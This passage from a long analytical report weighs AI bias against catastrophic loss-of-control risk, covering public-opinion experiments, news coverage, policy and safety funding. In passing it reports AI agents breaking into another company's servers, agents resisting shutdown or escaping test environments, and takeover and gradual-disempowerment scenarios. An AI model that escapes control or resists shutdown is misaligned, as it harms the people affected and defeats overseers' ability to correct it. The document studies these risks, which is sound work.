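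The history is more relevant to the probability estimates. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when these ideas were forming there, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story". Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, said that the framework for the discussion was in place before modern machine learning took off and has not changed since. If many of the people giving high estimates learned them from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true of agreement among critics who share a background and reject the danger.

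Gebru and Torres recommend that developers stop pursuing general systems and build ones with a defined task, because engineers can't test a machine for safety if nobody has said what it is for. Yudkowsky also wants developers to stop, although he reached that conclusion as a member of the movements Gebru and Torres criticise.

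## Whether the two kinds of harm can be separated

People with very different fears, such as Gebru and Yudkowsky, can want the same policy, so one might ask whether their fears need separate fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that they don't. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. Under this definition, a study of skewed face-recognition data and a study of agents that resist shutdown would both be safety research.

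Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that they often use the term more narrowly. For example, the online AI Alignment Forum's stated reason for existing is chiefly the danger that powerful misaligned systems pose to civilisation. Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the practice of identifying hazards in engineered systems and estimating how likely they are. That would exclude Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, because it is philosophy rather than engineering.

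Part of the case for the broad definition is that research on the two kinds of harm shares methods. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it is useful against either kind of harm. A language model can write both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both. Limiting AI safety to catastrophes from future systems would exclude a lot of research that people already call safety research. This argument is persuasive about methods, but separate fields can share methods, just as hospitals and police laboratories use the same microscopes.

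The rest of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is practical. They imagine a research community that chooses every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. They argue that a community that automatically favours future catastrophes would prevent less harm, because it would pass over some useful projects. It might also reward presentation, since if two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that mentioned future systems would get credit for safety work. Research on extinction would still come first in their preferred community if it prevented the most harm, although they suspect it wouldn't.

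This comparison favors the broad definition too much, because it assumes a community that can judge every project on its merits. A researcher who thinks extinction is likely and one who thinks the risk is negligible would rank the same projects in opposite orders. Working in the same field might make them argue more, which would be useful, but a funder would still have to decide which of them to believe.

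Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that the definition is trivial, since it excludes research on how AI could help people flourish, and much research on power, legitimacy and justice. That is a good answer, but it weakens the case for a merger, because many AI ethics researchers study power and justice. Whether the police should have face recognition at all, and what a court owes a defendant it has already wronged, are only partly questions about reducing harm. The broad definition includes bias as a source of harm but leaves some of the injustice of bias to another field.

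### Who decides what safety means

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had briefly led the White House science office, published the editorial "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. They argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists on their own, should decide which risks count and which values a safe system should serve. An engineer can measure how often a benefits system wrongly rejects a claim, but can't determine by measurement whether claimants should have the right to appeal to a person. The same principle applies to AI ethics researchers, who are also unelected.

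Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, argued for a broad view of AI risk in a speech in London on 1 November 2023, the day the first international AI Safety Summit opened. She suggested that the harm is existential for an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and for a family when biased face recognition puts a young father in prison. She wanted governments to address the full range of risks, including threats to humanity as a whole.

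Like Whittaker, Harris used "existential" for a disaster in one person's life, so her examples don't show that the two dangers are equally large. But her case for a broad policy doesn't depend on the word. A government that has wrongly imprisoned someone should release them, whatever else it is worried about. Harris also suggested that a flood of AI disinformation would be existential for democracy. This is a different kind of claim, because the damage could spread from individual victims to institutions everyone relies on.

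### From small harms to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an alternative to the usual extinction scenario. In the usual scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls *decisive*, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the alternative, which she calls *accumulative*, many smaller harms leave society unable to recover from a shock. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does not.

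Her main example takes place in 2040. In shortened form, the chain runs as follows:

1. Faked images and personalised propaganda become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
2. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves. AI profiling also singles out some people for unjustified scrutiny, which deepens inequality.
3. Trust in institutions declines. Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
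4. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people riot.
5. Years of propaganda have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems fail in hospitals and communication networks, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Discrimination plays only a small part in this chain. Kasirzadeh includes it under the infringement of rights and notes that not every social risk could become existential. Much of the danger comes from cyberattacks, engineered diseases and war, which many safety researchers already regard as possible catastrophes. The example is therefore a better argument for connecting AI safety with research on disinformation, surveillance and jobs than with dataset curation.

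Some of the links have evidence of their own. The audits of face recognition and health software establish that discrimination happens. On surveillance, Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece, and interviews and similar research on self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Such research can show how surveillance changes people's behaviour, but not how common the change is. Engineers have traced how local faults spread through power grids in the large blackouts of 2003. But most of the electricity in North America was back within days, and nobody has shown that AI has made a modern society less able to recover from such a shock.

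Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that today's world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered and countries used the same connections to distribute vaccines.

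A simple model shows what the accumulative argument needs. Let D be the damage a society has suffered, h the new damage that AI does each year, and r the share of existing damage that people repair each year. The following year's damage is

(1 − r)D + h

and over time D settles at h/r. Suppose that a shock would cause a permanent collapse if D were above 50. With h = 5 and r = 0.25, D settles at 20, so the society stays safe however long the harms continue. If distrust and broken institutions reduce r to 0.05, D climbs towards 100 and passes 50 on the way. Many small harms are not enough to cause a catastrophe in this model unless they also damage people's ability to repair them. Kasirzadeh does claim that this ability would shrink, but she says researchers still need simulations and historical data to test such claims.

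Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kasirzadeh neglects how societies repair themselves. He complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people organising to stop the decline. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Countries also regulate AI differently, so they need not all fail together. The criticism is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and includes citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account their resistance leads to more surveillance. Jedlička doesn't find resistance wholly reassuring either. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, and such a conflict might be the shock that Kasirzadeh has in mind.

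The model can also be used to examine whether work on bias prevents extinction. Suppose biased decisions account for 0.5 of the 5 units of new damage each year. With r at 0.05, ending bias would lower the eventual damage from 100 to 90, still far above the threshold. Bias could matter more by slowing repair, because people who have seen a court's software treat them unfairly may stop relying on courts to settle disputes. If fairer institutions raised r to 0.12, damage would settle at about 42 and the society would survive. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A researcher who audits hiring software therefore can't claim to lower the risk of extinction by any known amount, but the work is worth doing for the applicants' sake alone.

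### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how catastrophe could come slowly, without a final shock or an AI system that seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Businesses need workers, whose wages make them customers worth serving, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, a company or country that keeps people in charge will lose ground to one that doesn't.

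People would then have less influence even if elections continued and the economy grew. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and they could no longer afford what they need to live. A government might try to prevent this by taxing the profits from AI and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depended on them.

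Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live mainly on oil revenue as cases where governments need their citizens less and can become less answerable to them. These states are some evidence for that link, although they still need human soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues also note that workers have received about 60% of US output for more than a century. They take this as a sign of how much the economy depends on people, and argue that AI will be different from earlier machines because it could replace human thinking in nearly every job. Their central claim is still a forecast, and the 60% figure is also a reason to doubt it, since a century of automation barely changed that share.

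Bias has almost no role in this scenario. An employer could replace all its workers with software even if its hiring system treated every group equally and every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked. Kasirzadeh's chain depends on AI doing harm, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that does its job well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups both ideas under "gradual loss of control". Its pathway runs from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and people who can't afford basic necessities, with no step for discrimination, so fairer training data would not interrupt it, though employment policy might.

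### The case for two categories

Even if bias and loss of control could both contribute to a disaster, people would have to test for them differently. An auditor of hiring software needs enough cases to compare average results between groups. A team testing whether an agent can escape its test environment needs to find only one way out, because a single escape matters even if the agent is contained in almost every trial. The remedies also differ, since better labels can fix a health score but would not have helped in the coin game.

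The term "AI safety" can be too vague to guide anyone if it covers both kinds of harm. Suppose a law required every large AI company to employ ten safety researchers. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a company could comply by employing ten people who check for stereotypes and none who study loss of control, or the reverse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams. This might help the teams share methods, but a law would still have to name the harms it was meant to prevent.

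Many people who worry about extinction complain that "safety" has lost its meaning because companies apply it to chatbots that avoid swearing and offensive jokes. Some, including Yudkowsky, have adopted the deliberately clumsy name "AI notkilleveryoneism" to make their subject clear. They have a point, since a polite chatbot may still resist shutdown. A model can also discriminate without using offensive language, for example by marking down Black men's résumés, as the models in An and colleagues' study did. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that companies talk about future catastrophes to seem responsible while resisting effective regulation. The vagueness of "safety" makes it easier for companies to use either polite chatbots or talk of catastrophe to evade responsibility.

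Grouping both kinds of harm under "AI safety" can also produce fragile alliances. The safety researcher Andrew Critch uses the term *conflationary alliance* for a coalition whose members share a word but mean different things by it. Such a coalition can campaign for "AI safety" until it has to choose a policy. People who want an international halt to the most advanced training need governments to believe in one specific danger. If they win support by talking about every harm from AI, many of their supporters may be satisfied with better hiring software. Fairness campaigners, in turn, risk helping to create a safety agency that ignores discrimination.

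An alliance with a specific, limited aim avoids some of this trouble. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) mention algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI as areas where the camps might cooperate. They doubt this would win over everyone, because critics such as Bender don't regard the people who warn of extinction as natural allies.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

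For years, people called bias a "near-term" problem and extinction a "long-term" one. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that both labels are inaccurate, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future and failures of control could do serious harm within a decade, if they haven't already. The labels also imply a judgement, since "long-term" suggests foresight and "near-term" can make other people's priorities sound short-sighted. Häggström, from the safety side, also wants to drop the labels.

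In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that people used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for several separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, how soon or how lasting its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answers need not go together. A biased lending model is present technology with well-documented effects, but its influence on who can buy a house may affect a family's wealth for generations. A catastrophe involving a highly advanced system could be speculative and still be only a few years away.

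The common replacements have faults too, according to Bristow and colleagues. Calling only one camp "ethics" overlooks that duties to future generations are also an ethical question. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it endangers. "Misalignment" is too mild a word for software that unfairly deprives someone of a job.

Sætra and Danaher call the split into two camps "arbitrary and unnecessary". They keep the short-term and long-term labels, but their proposal doesn't need them. They would place each danger on a risk matrix, a grid that shows how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They tentatively rate bias as extremely likely with a lower overall impact, and runaway AI as unlikely with a very high impact. An organisation can then decide whether to tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity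 that causes it. Sætra and Danaher compare this to a chemical company that must prevent spills now while preparing for a future in which its business may no longer be viable.

The matrix makes it easier to see that an organisation can work on both dangers, but people still disagree about where each danger belongs on it. Bristow and colleagues consider the probability of uncontrollable AI one of the main real disagreements between the camps. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics regard choosing which risks to measure as itself political.

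### Which distinctions hold up

The two kinds of harm cannot be separated into present and future. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's servers, and future systems could discriminate. They also cannot be divided into technical and social problems. The health-cost software combined a technical fault with unequal access to care, and the July break-in combined software flaws with a company's decision to run tests without its usual monitoring. Kulveit and colleagues describe an existential risk whose causes are largely economic and political.

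Reversibility, in the sense of whether people can still correct the system, is a better way to tell the dangers apart. A court can withdraw biased software, but people could not correct a system after permanently losing control of it. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify because people could reverse it at first but might not realise when they no longer could.

The two harms also differ in breadth. Bias means that some people fare worse than others, so researchers find it by comparing groups. Extinction would kill everyone, so a test that looked only for unequal outcomes would miss the danger. A fairness audit therefore can't show whether people can control a system, and a system they can reliably switch off may still treat them unjustly.

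The evidence for the two kinds of harm also differs, though this could change. Researchers can count biased decisions, but for permanent loss of control they have only arguments and a few partial precedents. The slow scenarios fall in between because some of their early stages would be measurable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If both rose steadily while wages fell as a share of output, people could judge gradual disempowerment partly by what had already happened, as they do with bias.

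## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from bias

Governments and researchers could work on both bias and loss of control, even if these are different problems. Many critics of the extinction framing doubt that they do so in practice. According to these critics' distraction hypothesis, every headline or hearing about extinction leaves less attention for the people AI systems already harm.

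### What the critics argue

Days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They agreed with parts of the letter, such as its call for watermarks on synthetic media, but complained that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from companies to their products.

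The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised took a similar position that June. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote its closing dismissal of "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. Both men have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They reply that people can care about both dangers and that the two are connected. For example, if addictive algorithms are making a mental-health crisis worse, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat.

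Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender put more of the blame on industry in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They accuse company laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example is the voluntary commitments that AI executives made after meeting President Biden in the summer of 2023. Hanna and Bender call them toothless and think they hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real risks. In May 2026 Bender made a related complaint to the BBC about how companies describe their products. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying the firms tell people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour.

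Commentators returned to this hypothesis in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that fear of disobedient AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what its owners want. Its main example is Lavender, a tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. In Prospect, Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, warns that governments that build regulations around a "future fantasy" will lose sight of who holds power now.

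Bias had become less prominent in these complaints. Hanna and Bender's list of harms started with wrongful arrests and included discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. The list of present dangers in Prospect covers junk content, stolen intellectual property, energy use, hidden labour and lost jobs, but not discrimination. If bias has lost attention since 2023, talk of extinction is only one possible cause, and concern about other present harms may be another.

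Richards and colleagues argued in a 2023 Noema essay that talk of extinction from AI can distract because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. But they worried that it would draw attention away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Limited attention doesn't by itself determine what a new subject will displace. A story about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software or one about football, or it might lead an editor to commission more stories about all aspects of AI.

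The hypothesis also combines several claims that need different evidence. Researchers can use a survey experiment to test whether people who hear about extinction worry less about bias. To test whether journalists cover bias less, they have to count articles over time. The claim that politicians and officials neglect bias is the hardest to test, because that requires knowing what they would otherwise have done.

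### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the effect on ordinary people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only those the results supported.

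In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

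Participants in Study 1 judged what AI was capable of causing. Their answers might have mixed up how probable a harm was with how serious it would be, so participants in Study 2 rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 measured capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, with adjusted P values in brackets.

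| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

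A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and if all were false, three or four would probably still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjustment raises the P values to allow for this.

The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. Concern about immediate harms rose in five of the six estimates, although only the Study 1 estimate is clearly different from zero after adjustment.

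The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what the critics would predict, since a biased loan decision may look minor next to the end of humanity. The adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the threshold, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the result, because 0.049 would have been almost the same evidence. A better reason to doubt it is that Study 3 asked more people about impact and found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 for that rise implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among Americans like those in Study 3, but a small fall is still possible. Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't rule out that the fall in Study 2 came mainly from that study's British participants.

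Ratings are also an imperfect test of distraction, because a participant can rate every harm highly. In Study 3, people rated the potential impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones, even though existential risks include human extinction, which suggests that they weren't comparing the sizes of the harms. Hoes and Gilardi also used ranking questions in the first two studies, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on the ratings. Because their "immediate" harms include misinformation and lost jobs as well as bias, concern about bias could fall without much change in concern about immediate harms overall.

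Participants saw the headlines only once, on a survey panel, so the experiments can't show what months of alarming coverage would do. They are even less informative about newsrooms and legislatures, which have limited reporters and hearing days, because participants never had to give up one subject to make room for another.

Google searches from 2023 are a rough measure of what people looked for outside an experiment. After extinction was in the news that spring, searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics", Buolamwini and the AI Now Institute were higher than in the months before. General interest in AI might explain that. After adjustment for that interest, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies) in searches about existential risk went with a rise of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. It also went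 with a rise of 0.2 in searches for "algorithmic bias", but the range of that estimate included zero. Searches for "AI ethics" and copyright were lower when searches about existential risk were higher, by 0.1 and 0.3 for the same one-standard-deviation rise.

These figures are weak evidence against distraction. The adjustment assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. "Copyright" also covers much besides AI. Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster at about the same time, but that doesn't show people were paying more attention to bias. Journalists covering the extinction statement wanted critics to quote, and many of the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction.

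The claim that extinction talk makes the public less worried about present harms has little support. The experiments, which are the best evidence available, showed at most a small or inconsistent effect.

### What people put first

People can worry about AI when asked but hardly think about it otherwise. The data scientist David Shor found that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival, according to The Nation. But in Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of people name AI or advances in computing as the most important problem. The wording explains part of the gap, because saying that AI "could pose a threat" is a weak claim. The polls also measure different things. Concern about AI is high, but its *salience*, meaning its prominence among the issues people care about, is very low.

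Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found much the same in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In October 2025, the researchers then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition. Respondents saw each message about three times on average and, unlike in the rating experiments, had to choose between messages.

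Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a mass movement around extinction, and it weakens the claim that talk of extinction easily captures the public's attention.

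The findings aren't good news for campaigners against bias either. None of the six themes was specifically about bias, and the closest, inequality, also did poorly overall, although it appealed more to people aged 25 to 34. Trippenbach and colleagues mention bias, job disruption and extinction as subjects that may seem remote from daily life. People do respond more to nearer harms, but many seem to think of these as harms to their own job or children, and fewer expect a biased algorithm to affect them.

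However, three messages can't represent a whole theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the entire score for mental health. The researchers are also campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously but argue for talking to the public about jobs and children instead, so the results suit their strategy. They ran the test almost eleven months before Coxon's resignation, and messages about extinction might do better now.

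### News coverage

Extinction was a fairly small part of news coverage of AI's harms between 2022 and 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the negative effects each article described, which produced 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles, and sorted these into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

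How much readers hear about bias may depend more on which outlets they follow than on how much attention extinction gets. Using articles from six countries over the same period, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks. They also cite a 2018 study of British news, published years before the extinction statement, in which left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and national security.

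Neither count directly measures distraction. In the larger study, the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. A total for nearly three years can hide a few weeks in which extinction dominated, as it may have around the 2023 statement. The total also gives a story that millions read the same weight as one that hardly anyone opened.

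On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, posted on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days.

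The attack on Hugging Face in July had received far less public attention, although it was an actual failure of control and outside investigators had confirmed it. This was because hacking is in the news every day and the attack did no known harm to ordinary people, while anyone can understand a warning that they might die. The critics are therefore right that a frightening forecast can get more coverage than a well-documented event. But this event was itself evidence about loss of control, so the comparison is not evidence of whether bias lost coverage.

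Lichtenberg thinks a more mundane dispute, over data centres, made the public readier for Coxon's message than for earlier ones. In early 2026 a majority of Americans came to oppose new data centres. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried that their electricity rates would rise. If he is right, anger about a present harm helped the extinction warning spread. That could mean that attention to one problem with AI increases attention to others, or that a more dramatic story took over a complaint about electricity bills, and the number of views doesn't show which.

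There were also more accidental causes. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and several colleagues backed him in public. One was Samuel Marks, who had co-written the 2025 study of racial and gender bias in hiring decisions by language models, so he at least had given attention to both extinction risk and bias.

Lichtenberg also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen with both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right or wrong.

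Some of the critics' complaints are about how journalists cover extinction rather than how often. Prospect describes the BBC's interview with Hinton on 9 September, in which the presenter responded to his view of the risk, "Wow. Oh my god." Bender objects that journalists treat people in the industry as experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". That is a fair criticism of an interviewer who doesn't ask where an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction came from, even if newspapers are covering bias as much as ever.

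Extinction clearly received a great deal of news coverage in September 2026, but there is no good evidence that this reduced coverage of bias. The Nation and Prospect both used Coxon's resignation to write about other harms, which is a small sign that coverage of extinction can give its critics a chance to raise their own concerns. A proper test would count articles about discrimination before and after a burst of news like this one, and compare the change with the change in articles about unrelated subjects.

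### The agenda of decision-makers

Politicians and officials can change their priorities even if the public doesn't. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions largely determine policy when few voters rank an issue highly. A company could therefore change the agenda by convincing a few dozen officials that extinction was the main danger, without affecting any opinion poll. Hanna and Bender suspect something close to this in their Scientific American article, and an experiment on a survey panel can't test it.

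Events in 2023 offer only limited support for the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias. That October, five months after the extinction statement, Biden issued an executive order on AI that addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini had warned that talk of hypothetical existential harms could divert lawmakers' attention, but she welcomed the order as quite comprehensive. In the second half of the year, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

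Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the hypothesis better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias. An international meeting can reasonably concentrate on dangers that no country can handle alone. But displacement could look much the same to those taking part, who would all agree that bias matters and that some other body should deal with it.

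A few months of policy can't settle the question. Officials may have been working on discrimination well before extinction became a popular subject, in which case the executive order partly reflects earlier priorities. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one. Nobody can observe what Biden or Congress would have done in 2023 without the extinction statement.

Environmental policy offers a longer record. Air pollution contributes to roughly a tenth of all deaths worldwide, and burning fuel causes both air pollution and climate change. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen in high-income and middle-income countries over the past three decades, despite decades of concern about the climate. This is some evidence that concern about long-term dangers doesn't crowd out work on immediate ones, but it is weak, because the share might have fallen faster if campaigners had talked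 less about the climate. The comparison also makes the two AI concerns look more compatible than they are, because closing a coal-fired power station helps with both environmental problems, whereas correcting a biased health score does nothing to stop an agent from escaping its test environment.

The response to Coxon in 2026 shows how quickly politicians can take up the risk of extinction. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg, and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. These were mostly statements, and they are not evidence of what the politicians would otherwise have been doing. Politicians were also still responding to present harms. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania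 had both moved to pause or restrict data centres, but they were responding to local opposition to the buildings, and their actions did not help people whom biased software had turned down for a job.

Critics also disagree about how talk of extinction affects regulation. Hanna and Bender fear that it produces weak promises instead of rules. The Nation reports that David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to bring in rules that would protect established companies from competition. Both could be right about different proposals, but anyone who argues that extinction talk is a distraction in general has to explain how it can lead to both too little regulation and too much.

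Talk of extinction therefore plausibly drew attention away from bias at particular meetings, such as the 2023 summit, where the organisers had a fixed number of sessions to fill. For policy as a whole, there is too little evidence to support this claim or rule it out.

Attention to other harms could also help reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues advise people who fear extinction to campaign on jobs and children, because public anger about those could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. These measures would also help against a catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental cause. They admit that the approach might not work and that lawmakers might stop at parental controls for chatbots. Independent audits could also help people treated unfairly by biased software,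 provided that lawmakers require auditors to compare results across groups.

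## Who pays for work on each concern

A large budget for work on one concern doesn't show that work on the other lost funding. Work on extinction can take money or staff from work on bias only if both draw on the same donors, company budgets or trained people. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million a year to groups that fight discrimination by software, and nobody funds safety research. If the foundation moves $4 million of that to safety research, the groups lose $4 million. If a new donor provides the $4 million for safety research instead, the groups lose nothing, although their share of the total falls from 100% to 71%.

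A fall in fairness work's share of funding is poor evidence that safety work displaced it. Researchers could learn more by following the same donors for several years and checking whether those that began funding safety cut their fairness grants more than similar donors that did not. They would also need to know which applications the donors refused, since a list of grants leaves out the groups that closed for lack of money. Foundations rarely publish their refusals, so the available evidence is mostly about who gives and what else they might have funded.

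### Money for catastrophic risks

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which also makes grants, lists 13 main funders. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his study of power-seeking AI. The bulletin lists the foundation's funding as $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

The 2025 figure combines $324.3 million in public grants from Coefficient's AI fund with $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks, according to a footnote. The foundation's own account, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people and starting organisations. The two totals cover different things, and the public database is incomplete. For example, it omits a $160 million grant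 that Coefficient announced in July 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in the same three areas in 2026, and that it committed $352 million in August alone. Grantees won't spend all of this in 2026 because some grants run for several years. Redwood, a research organisation, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. If every commitment lasted two years, $1 billion would pay for $500 million of work a year.

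Older estimates are far lower, at about $46 million for 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the foundation's AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million, less than a third of the $168 million that Coefficient itself reports for that year. The gap must come from what people counted, probably because the lower figure leaves out much of the security work and fieldbuilding. The wiki's total of $336 million for 2017 to 2024 also comes from an outside analysis rather than from the foundation, as Longterm Wiki (2026) notes. Coefficient's own figures suggest rapid growth, about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, but comparing the $46 million estimate for 2023 with $1 billion for 2026 would suggest more than twentyfold growth.

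Manifund's entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is unreliable. It includes a $200 million target from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, but Longview has taken down the page that set the target. It also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another.

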